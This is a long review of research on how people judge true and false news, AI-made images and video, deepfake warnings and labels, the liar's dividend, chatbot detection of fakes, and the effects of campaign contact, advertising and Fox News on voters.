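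A Republican is about as good at telling true stories from false ones when they flatter Democrats as when they flatter Republicans, but she believes fewer of the stories that flatter Democrats, whether they are true or not. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) call this "myside bias" and treat it as a separate source of error from poor discernment. Lessons in spotting fakes therefore won't help someone who mainly errs by dismissing true reports about her own party's scandals.

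Sultan and colleagues found the same pattern, and it was somewhat stronger among people who scored well on a test of analytical thinking. This would fit the idea that clever people use their skill to defend what they want to believe, but the effect was small, and some large studies have not found it.

Motivated reasoning could explain partisan doubt, but so could different prior beliefs, as they did for the two readers of the story about the bribed mayor. Sultan and colleagues add that partisans may believe their own side's headlines because they have seen more of them and so find them familiar.

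### Who does well

The 31 experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled contain 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people, enough to compare groups. Older people were better than younger people at telling true from false and more inclined to call any headline false. This is surprising because earlier research found that older Americans share more misinformation online. They may share things for reasons other than accuracy, and the older people who take part in online studies are probably more familiar with the internet than others their age.

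Education made no clear difference to how well participants told true headlines from false ones, though more educated participants were slightly more likely to call any headline true. Participants who thought more analytically did much better. The experiments measured analytical thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. It isn't clear why people who solve these puzzles also judge headlines better. They may try harder or know more about which sources to trust.

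Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true news from false, by 0.42 on a scale where average skill was 1.19. Sultan and colleagues suggest that the two groups encounter different news, since Republicans see more articles from unreliable websites and misinformation more often favours conservative positions. The analysis left out independents, who include many of the voters campaigns most want to reach.

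A different kind of experiment tests whether people know what has happened. For *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, Angelucci and Prat (2024) had a panel of journalists pick each month's three most important stories about the US federal government from the Reuters news wire. They added three false stories, either taken from Snopes or invented by the journalists. About 15,000 Americans then tried to pick out the three true stories, for money, in 11 monthly surveys. In an example from The Journalist's Resource, the true story was that the Ukrainian president had pleaded with Congress for help, and the false one was that President Biden had signed a bill making climate change lessons compulsory in schools.

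Angelucci and Prat estimate that 82% of people would choose the true story from a typical pair of one true and one false story. Some would be guessing, so Angelucci and Prat also estimated how confident people would be. About 47% would give odds of at least nine to one on the true story, 3% would give such odds on the false one, and the other half would be unsure. Which party a story favored changed the chance of a correct choice by only two percentage points, but an older, well-paid White man with a college degree was 18 points more likely to choose correctly than someone with none of these characteristics.

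College graduates did better than others in these quizzes but not in the experiments that Sultan and colleagues analysed, probably because the tasks differ. People can often judge an odd headline by its plausibility, but they can recognise the month's main news only if they have already come across it, and graduates may follow the news more closely. In a survey just before the 2020 presidential election, undecided voters knew less than decided voters. This is worrying because misleading messages can have the most influence on people who have neither a firm preference nor the facts.

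These figures fit Downs's account of ignorance better than Caplan's account of irrationality, because far more people were unsure than were confidently wrong. But they do not refute Caplan, who was writing about beliefs on matters such as trade, where people know the same events and disagree about causes. Everyone in the quizzes could also earn money for right answers, so the results cannot show whether people would have answered worse without it. Angelucci concluded gloomily in the American Economic Association's *Information inequality* (2024) that Americans largely agree on what is true but "draw completely different conclusions from that".

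### The false stories may be too easy

Nearly all headline experiments use false stories that fact-checkers have already identified. The results may overstate how well people can spot false news, because the experiments leave out false stories that nobody has recognized as false, and because some participants may remember hearing that a famous fake was false.

Three papers avoided the problem by collecting headlines from news sites as they appeared and having participants and fact-checkers judge them at about the same time. All 10,170 participants were American. Pfänder and Altay report that discernment in these studies was below their overall average, and that people erred towards believing too much. The evidence that people generally lean towards doubt therefore depends on how researchers choose the stories. New headlines are also closer to what voters see in the last week of a campaign,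 when a false claim may reach them before any fact-check does.

Experimenters also prompt people to think about accuracy by asking them to judge it. Someone scrolling through a feed may be looking for jokes or news of friends and never wonder whether a headline is true. Pfänder and Altay acknowledge that their participants may have been more discerning than they would be at home.

Yet people at home can also protect themselves in ways the experiments don't allow, such as avoiding websites they distrust, looking a story up or asking a friend. It is uncertain whether seeing the source's name helps. Sultan and colleagues found that people did better in experiments that displayed it, whereas Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference, but both compared separate studies that also differed in other ways. Headlines are only one kind of evidence, and spotting a deepfake may take different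 skills.

### True stories that mislead

Headline experiments sort stories into true and false, so they leave out accurate stories that give a false impression. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured how much this matters for COVID-19 vaccines in a paper in *Science*. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method. The researchers first showed thousands of people headlines chosen at random from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each one changed their intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on features such as plausibility. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health.

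The team then used ratings by ordinary people and a language-processing program to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They combined each link's predicted effect with the number of people who had seen it.

False claims, such as that the vaccines contained microchips, were the more persuasive when people saw them, lowering the intention to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* (2024). But the links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got only 8.7 million views, which was 0.3% of the total and about 0.04 views for each of Facebook's 233 million American users. The researchers estimated that these links lowered the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 points per user. They estimated that stories that cast doubt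 on the vaccine but had not been flagged lowered it by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

Many of those stories came from respected news outlets. The most widely seen, from the Chicago Tribune, reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination and that officials were investigating. It got 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people probably saw only the headline.

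The headline was accurate, but it told readers almost nothing about the vaccine's safety. Suppose that one in 1,000 healthy adults dies in an ordinary year. If ten million of them get a harmless vaccine, about 380 will still die within two weeks. An editor can truthfully report any of these deaths, and readers who don't think about the rest of the ten million will take the story as a warning. In a headline experiment, a reader who marked the story as true would be scored as correct, even if it had just persuaded her to refuse the vaccine.

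The size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers measured intentions rather than vaccinations, and they had to predict the effect of most links from the 130 they had tested. People answering a survey also read headlines more carefully than people scrolling through Facebook. But if this inflated every effect by the same proportion, the 46-fold gap would remain, because it comes almost entirely from how many people saw each kind of story. The gap might be different for other subjects, since few election issues produce true and alarming anecdotes as steadily as a new vaccine does.

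### Repetition makes claims feel true

A propagandist can choose both what to report and how often to repeat it. In six of the experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled, participants said whether they had seen each headline before. They were much more likely to call familiar headlines true, which made them more accurate on true headlines and less accurate on false ones. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled?* calls this the strongest effect in the analysis.

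These answers alone cannot show that repetition caused belief, since people may think they remember a headline because it sounds plausible. But when researchers control what people see, they still find that repetition increases belief, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. According to the reviews that Sultan and colleagues cite, it occurs at all levels of cognitive ability and even when people already know the right answer. In tests with trivia statements, it has lasted for months. The usual explanation is that people process familiar statements more easily and take this ease as a sign of truth.

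Treating repetition as a sign of truth is often reasonable, because a claim that many people repeat has usually survived some checking. This shortcut fails when one sender controls the repetition. If ten accounts repeat a rumour from one gossip site, the tenth post will probably feel truer than the first, even to a voter who knows that one office runs all ten accounts.

Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. Asking people to judge whether a headline is true has shown some promise, but few people make that judgment without being asked while scrolling.

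### Whether correction and training help

Researchers have tested many ways to improve people's judgement. Fact-checks and warning labels address particular claims, while accuracy prompts remind people to consider whether something is true. Media literacy training teaches general habits, such as leaving a website to see what other sources say about it. Inoculation, also called prebunking, warns people about a manipulative technique and shows them a harmless example so they can recognise it later.

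Fact-checks and labels reduce belief in false stories, but often only modestly, according to the review of research in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). People also continue to draw conclusions from claims they know to be false. For example, a voter may accept that a politician never took a bribe but still feel that he is corrupt. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports similarly modest effects on conspiracy beliefs. Labelling some false stories may also lead people to assume that unlabelled ones are true, according to *Belief in False Information* (2026).

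Accuracy prompts seem to improve what people share. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of research on health misinformation, cites a meta-analysis of 20 experiments in which prompts made people less likely to share false headlines. Such prompts can help someone who isn't using their ability to spot false headlines, but they are less helpful to someone who lacks that ability.

The evidence on training is harder to interpret because many studies measured only belief in false news. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants, and both of its main outcomes concern misleading content. Only 12 of the 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* reported how well people told credible from misleading information.

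In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford recounts the dispute that followed. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games using signal detection theory. They concluded that players had become more suspicious of all news and no better at telling true from false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues replied in 2025 with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which covered 33 experiments and more than 37,000 participants. They found that inoculation made people better at telling true news from false without making them more distrustful.

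Stafford thinks the reply strengthens the case for inoculation but does not settle it, because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the group tends to use false stories with unrealistically obvious warning signs, more experiments of the same kind will not reveal the problem. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) has since added another negative result. It found no evidence that Bad News, a game in which players act as producers of fake news, improved people's ability to tell true Indian headlines from fake ones. Two of these three researchers also wrote the 2023 critique, so a test by a group with no stake in the argument would be more informative than another from either side.

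Methods other than inoculation raise the same concern. *From emergence to amplification* cites a 2024 finding by Hoes and colleagues that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation can all make people more suspicious of true information as well as false. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports more encouraging results from an October trial. A full briefing on misinformation lowered average belief in false claims from 3.03 to 2.80 on a seven-point scale, while belief in true claims stayed at about 5.1. The estimated effect on true claims was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error was about 0.22 points either way, nearly as large as the improvement on false claims.

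Effects are also smaller outside surveys. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about manipulation techniques and tested some of them on YouTube users. The most effective one was about false dichotomies, in which a speaker presents two options as if there were no others. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that its average effect was a Cohen's h of 0.13. Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions, and 0.13 would mean, for example, that about 56.5% of viewers recognised the technique instead of 50%.

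Recognising a technique is also easier than using that knowledge unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, note that inoculated people can name the techniques when researchers ask them directly. But when the team tested inoculation against emotional manipulation in a social media feed, it had little effect. Techniques are also an unreliable guide to truth. An honest report of a massacre will use emotional language, and the headline about the doctor's death was misleading without using any of these techniques.

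Few trials check how long the benefits last. In *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 35 of the 42 studies measured the effect immediately after the intervention. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) surveys the longer studies, whose results differ. Fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom still had an effect two weeks later, but the effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada disappeared within weeks. Some inoculation effects have lasted for weeks, while gains from media literacy training fade without reinforcement. In India, even an hour of in-person training did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation.

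A side effect too small for a trial to detect could outweigh even a lasting benefit. Suppose a course lowers the share of false stories people accept by ten percentage points. In the feed with 50 false stories out of 1,000, this prevents five mistakes. If the course also lowers acceptance of the 950 true stories by just over half a percentage point, it causes five new ones. The margin of error in the 2026 briefing trial, as a share of the whole scale, was about seven times as large as that drop in acceptance of true stories.

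## Experiments with AI-made images, recordings and text

Researchers who test headlines ask people only whether a story is true. AI-made material raises three questions: whether people can tell that a machine made it, whether they believe what it says, and whether it changes their view of a candidate. The ad about Schumer used fake footage of him saying words that were really his. A viewer who spots the fake may wrongly conclude that he never said them, while one who takes the footage for real correctly believes that he did. Either viewer may end up liking him less.

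*Beyond Credibility* (2025) describes an experiment with 802 people that compared a deepfake, a crudely edited video and a real video in a false context. All three gave the same false message about the same politician, but people's answers differed. Viewers found the deepfake hard to believe, yet it left them with a false impression of the facts and a worse opinion of the politician.

### Spotting AI-made material

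In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 short videos each (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Half were real footage and half were made with the AI video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants correctly judged whether a video was real or AI-made 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did almost equally well on both kinds. The clips were silent and showed everyday scenes, so a political speech with sound might be easier or harder to judge.

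Participants' confidence didn't predict their scores well. The bottom quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Luck explains part of this. With only 18 clips, the scores of equally skilled people would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 14. Overconfident participants were also more willing to share clips they believed were real, though this doesn't show that overconfidence made them share.

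Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar average accuracy of 60% among 87 people. But according to Xue and colleagues, participants in that experiment got only 43% right on clips that a model had generated from a written description alone, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Results for still images vary far more. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) collected 120 difficult cases, and his 165 users got 54% right. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85% on portraits. Pavão chose Midjourney images that were hard to recognize as AI-made, as a propagandist would, so his figure is probably closer to how voters would do against a careful deceiver.

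All these rates go out of date quickly. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people did much worse on images from more advanced models. It also cites a large 2024 cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance with images, audio and text. That study is now mainly of historical interest, as is the 85% rate for portraits made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. People would probably do worse with newer generators' output.

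Text gives readers even fewer clues. PsyPost's *Voters find AI generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* describes an experiment in which the AI's answers used a wider vocabulary and more abstract nouns than the politicians' real ones, but readers did not seem to notice. Professional editors can miss AI-written text too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 invented news stories in small and medium-sized outlets, and some legitimate outlets published them.

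### Deepfakes compared with ordinary false reports

Deepfakes may not be a new kind of threat, because in one experiment people believed false videos about as readily as false text. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with a professional actor to make deepfakes of political scandals that never happened. In autumn 2020 they showed these to some of a representative sample of 5,724 Americans and gave others the same stories as text or audio. The videos deceived 42% of viewers, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Gaskell's *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*. The videos lowered opinions of their target, Senator Elizabeth Warren, but only about as much as other fake news and ordinary attack ads did, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than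 other fake news, research finds*.

Those deepfakes are six years old, so the result may no longer hold for today's more realistic ones. Later experiments disagree about how video compares with text. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* tested political deepfakes on 443 people, using videos that a first-year undergraduate had made quickly with easily available online tools. The videos gave some people false memories of scandals and in some cases cut their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported similar results. An invented story was "remembered" by 23% of those who watched it and 22% of those who read it, and the text version reduced support for the politician more.

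Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found instead that fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to an innocent politician, while text-only fakes did not. In this experiment with 2,085 participants, the damage extended to voting intentions. However, videos faked with ordinary editing did as much harm as deepfakes, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Dan therefore agrees with Barari and colleagues that AI itself added little to the persuasive power of a lie. AI has instead lowered the cost of production, so a student can now make a fake video that once required a studio.

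More recently, Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reported that deepfakes changed opinions as much as authentic videos did, and that most viewers failed to recognise them. TechBuzz News (2026) reported a roughly 84% chance that a viewer would believe such a fake. That is twice the rate from 2020, although the two teams used different videos, which may explain some of the difference.

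Spotting a fake does not fully protect its target. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which politicians lost standing even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. The videos had small visual glitches and used voice actors, which gave viewers more clues than a current generator would.

### What labels and warnings do

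If people cannot spot AI-made material themselves, platforms could label it for them. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-made images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. People's willingness to share the posts fell less, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and 92% of them believed what they were told. The labels made no significant difference to how far participants changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message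 was.

It is reasonable to discount AI-made images more than AI-written arguments. An image is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, so learning that AI made it should remove most of its value as evidence. An argument for paying student athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. Readers have more reason to care who wrote a message when it contains facts they cannot check, because they then have to trust the writer.

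*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that labels also made people doubt headlines that were true or that a human had written. They assumed that AI had produced the whole story by itself. A label would therefore reduce the credibility of both a reporter who used AI only to tidy up an accurate article and someone who used it to invent one.

A warning can go further and say that a particular video is a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a video in which an invented local official appears to admit taking a bribe. An actor played the official in the real version, and the researchers replaced his face with another to make the deepfake. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The table shows the average ratings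 from the second of three experiments.

| Warning before the video | Real video | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| Deepfake videos exist | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| This video is a deepfake | 1.29 | 0.62 |

A control group heard slot-machine noise in place of the incriminating words and gave an average rating of −0.29. Compared with this group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with a specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the video's influence. Even participants who said they believed the warning tended to rely on the confession.

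The general warning was about as effective against the deepfake, but it also lowered the rating of the real confession by 0.69 points. A campaign to remind voters that deepfakes exist could therefore help guilty politicians as well as innocent ones. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that participants may have treated the video as part of a story they had been asked to judge. A short story about a bribe usually includes a confession for a reason, even if the confession is fake.

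*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake video in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Viewers who were warned about the video thought the politician less guilty than viewers who were not, but guiltier than people who never saw it. Some remaining suspicion was justified, since the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false".

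Spearing and colleagues had expected British viewers to trust the witness less when she spoke with an Indian accent, but the viewers trusted her more. The researchers suggest that flaws in an AI-made voice may be easier to hear in a familiar accent.

### What a missing label tells people

No platform can find and label every fake, and when some stories are labelled, people trust the unlabelled ones more. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Some of this extra trust is rational. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 genuine videos and 100 fakes, so that 91% are genuine. If the platform labels half the fakes, 95% of the unlabelled videos are genuine. But 50 fakes remain unlabelled, so a viewer would be wrong to assume that somebody has checked every video without a label.

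Another approach is to mark genuine recordings, for example with a digital signature that the camera adds. A missing mark then makes a recording less credible instead of more. If 900 of the 1,000 genuine videos carry a signature and none of the 100 fakes do, the unsigned videos consist of 100 genuine ones and 100 fakes. The chance that an unsigned video is genuine falls from 91% to 50%, even though the number of fakes hasn't changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this loss of credibility as a price on not signing. If a bystander filmed police violence on an old phone that couldn't sign videos, the footage would be less credible, which would benefit the officers.

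### The liar's dividend

In this example, the officers could falsely say that the video was AI-made. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". This benefit depends on how common voters think fakes are.

Suppose a genuine recording captures a mayor insulting her voters, and she says it is a deepfake. An innocent mayor would say the same, so voters cannot simply dismiss her denial. If they think that 2 in 100 such recordings are fake, and that every politician denies them, they should put the chance that she is innocent at 2%. If they think that 30 in 100 are fake, the chance is 30%. Her lie becomes more believable if some politicians admit that genuine recordings of them are real. If half do, the 100 recordings produce 30 true denials and 35 false ones, and the chance that the mayor is innocent rises to 46%. Some voters who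 had turned against her may then give her the benefit of the doubt.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the tactic of calling a true story fake in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read an invented reply that called the story fake, while others read no reply. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

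Among people who read about the scandal, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share who would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Opposition also fell among supporters of the other party, so partisan loyalty cannot fully explain the effect.

Falsely calling a scandal fake mostly failed when people had watched it on video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, of 0.14 SD, and it came from the November 2022 experiment, when politicians blamed their opponents. Wider awareness of deepfakes may explain that gain, since only 8% of participants had never heard of them, down from 22% in early 2021. But the experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. Calling a story fake worked better than apologising, by 0.10 SD, but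 not measurably better than simply denying it. Lying politicians may therefore have been able to get much of the same benefit from a simple denial long before deepfakes existed.

It is also unclear how the tactic works. The last experiment used the most direct question, whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. In earlier experiments, which used vaguer questions, belief did not clearly drop even where support rose. Some voters may reward a politician for fighting back whether or not they believe the denial. None of the comparisons with a silent politician showed a loss of trust in the media.

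A newer experiment had a different result for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 Germans, most of them students, genuine footage of an American politician slurring a speech. Participants who read that the politician called it a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, against 3.0 for those who read an apology. They were also more inclined to think the video was fake, but this explained only about a sixth of the difference. No group saw a politician stay silent, so much of the gap could come from the damage done by admitting to being drunk at work. The experiment shows that lying worked better than confessing, but it does not overturn the finding that lying about a video is usually no better than saying nothing.

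Voters do not always believe a politician who claims that an authentic recording is AI-made. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people in Sudan responded when the politician Mubarak Ardol made this claim in a tweet. Most rejected it because the recording contained inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI could not produce. They were right that the recording was authentic, but their reasoning will stop working as AI learns to imitate such speech, and could then lead them to accept a fake.

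### Asking a chatbot

A voter who is unsure whether an image is real might ask a chatbot. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested this approach between February and August 2026. They first gave six chatbots false claims about American elections, such as that voting machines were rigged. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six consistently refused to endorse the claims but made some factual errors. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

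The chatbots did much worse with AI-made images, audio and video. Most could not identify them as fake, even when they had generated the images themselves. This makes sense because journalists and courts have written a great deal about claims of rigged voting machines, but a new image of a stranger stuffing ballots into a drop box has no such coverage. A voter who has just received good answers about election conspiracies may also trust the chatbot's verdict on the image.

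*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the best AI models now beat young adults at spotting AI-made faces, though the models' confidence is a less reliable guide to whether they are right. Chatbots could also check for the digital labels that a new California law requires in AI-generated images. But they still failed when the Brennan Center repeated its test in October, after the law had taken effect. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that most of them do not check for the labels.

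## Field and natural experiments on campaigns and partisan media

In deepfake studies, participants usually answer questions minutes after watching, without hearing from the other side in between. Real campaigns have to reach voters who are busy with other things, and any effect must last until election day. Field experiments, which randomly assign real messages to people in their everyday lives, can test whether campaigns manage this.

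### Visits, calls and mailers

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. In every experiment, a real campaign decided whom to contact and what to say. The earlier experiments suggest that contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about one voter in 800. Even on the most optimistic reading of the data, it wins over only one in 175.

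In the new experiments, door-to-door canvassers from a group called Working America began every conversation in the same way, then gave some voters a political message and others an unrelated one. Both groups therefore consisted only of people who open the door to canvassers, which makes them comparable. Across these experiments and earlier studies of visits and phone calls, the average gain was 0.58 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points.

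Bad canvassing does not explain the null result, because the same group raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. Zaller's model could explain it if voters never received the message, but a canvasser who talks to a voter on her doorstep knows that she heard it. Replies from the other side don't explain it either, because the voters who heard the message were chosen at random and a rival campaign could not have targeted them.

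The effect of contact depends heavily on its timing. The table shows four cases in which researchers measured the effect of early contact twice. In three of them, they also tested the same kind of contact near the election. The figures are percentage points of support, and only those in the first column of results are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
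|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Rick Perry's television ads in Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, 2016 Senate race in Ohio | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, 2015 special election in Washington state | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

The effect of Perry's ads disappeared within a week. A consultant who tested any of these messages months before the election and measured the effect immediately would have reported that the message worked.

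Kalla and Broockman argue that an early message gives voters something new to think about, whereas by the last weeks voters have heard both sides and settle most of their remaining doubts by party label. Contact does work when the ballot has no party labels. It moved votes on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 points. The average for primaries was 4.5 points, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could be zero.

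Kalla and Broockman also found a few exceptions close to general elections. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position. It then wrote to tell those voters that the Republican senator did not consistently share it. Many had not known this, and the letters corrected their mistake and moved votes by about four points. Kalla and Broockman warn that such rare results could be flukes, but if this one is real, persuasion helped these voters act on their own aims.

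The null results do not show that voters see through manipulation. Working America's canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then described the candidates' records on it. A voter trying to choose well would want that information, yet near the election it changed almost no votes. Each experiment also tested only one extra contact, so an entire campaign could still have an effect. Campaigns can also win by raising turnout, which Working America increased by nearly two points in North Carolina in 2016.

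### Advertisements

Kalla and Broockman had little evidence on television and online ads, which take up much of a campaign's budget. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) filled part of this gap with 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks, they showed some participants that week's most prominent campaign ads and others an ad for car insurance. On average, a campaign ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions could be due to chance.

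Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects on particular people. Ads did not sway independents more than partisans, and attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. Ads also worked no better in the primaries than in the general election, contrary to what Kalla and Broockman's theory would predict.

Campaigns' own tests give slightly larger figures. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed 617 ads that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The average ad moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in races for lower offices in 2018, 1.2 points in those races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. These effects were measured immediately, in people who watched because a survey asked them to, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much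 smaller effects in the field. Coppock argued in Yale University's *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that effects of this size could still decide a close election.

Hewitt and colleagues also found that some ads persuaded more than others, but no theory predicted well which ones would. Features that made ads more persuasive in 2018 did not do so in 2020. Campaigns therefore have to test their ads to learn which ones work, and the study's simulations suggest spending over 10% of the media budget on testing. Rich campaigns gain most because they can show the best ad to millions of people. Testing is one way persuaders adapt to their audience, and it works equally well for honest and misleading ads.

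### Fox News and the cable lineup

Many people watch the same news channel every week for years, so experiments on single ads may be a poor guide to its influence. The conservative Fox News Channel launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies carried it in about 20% of American towns. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, compared presidential votes in 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in towns without it.

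Suppose the Republican share rises from 46% to 50% in a town that gets Fox, and from 44% to 47.5% in a town that doesn't. Comparing the increases, 4 and 3.5 points, gives an estimated effect of half a point. Comparing only the final shares would be misleading, because the towns already differed before Fox arrived. The estimate is correct only if the Republican share would have risen equally in both towns without Fox. If cable companies added Fox first in places that were already turning conservative, the estimate would be too high. DellaVigna and Kaplan argue that which towns got Fox was largely accidental, after accounting for measurable differences between them. Their results also held when they allowed for differences between counties and between congressional districts.

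"The Fox News Effect: Media Bias and Voting" estimates that Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how one counts the audience. A gain of half a percentage point in the Republican vote share is one voter in 200. If 10 of those 200 watch the channel, it has persuaded one viewer in ten, but if 30 watch, it has persuaded one in thirty.

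Even the low estimate could have mattered in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If a fifth of the state's six million voters lived in towns with Fox, a gain of 0.4 points would have come to about 4,800 votes.

Once nearly every town had Fox, researchers needed another source of accidental variation in who watched it. They used the channel's number, since people who flick upwards from channel 2 are more likely to stop at channel 30 than at channel 65. Suppose households watch ten more minutes of Fox a week where it has a low number, and Republicans do 0.2 points better there. Dividing 0.2 by 10 gives an effect of 0.02 points for each extra weekly minute. According to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on how people respond to fake news, Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used this method in 2017 and obtained results similar to DellaVigna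 and Kaplan's.

The method fails if cable companies gave Fox low channel numbers in places where they expected conservative customers. It is also unreliable if the channel number barely affects viewing. If the difference in viewing were one minute instead of ten, a chance difference of 0.1 points in the vote would look like a large effect per minute of viewing.

*Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) uses the gap between the channel numbers of Fox and its liberal rival MSNBC in one analysis, which reduces the risk of bias because anything that affects both channels equally cancels out. Local newspapers had a more Republican slant where people watched more Fox relative to MSNBC. Fox may therefore influence people who never watch it, so dividing its effect on votes by its audience can overstate how many viewers it persuaded.

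### Independent television in Russia

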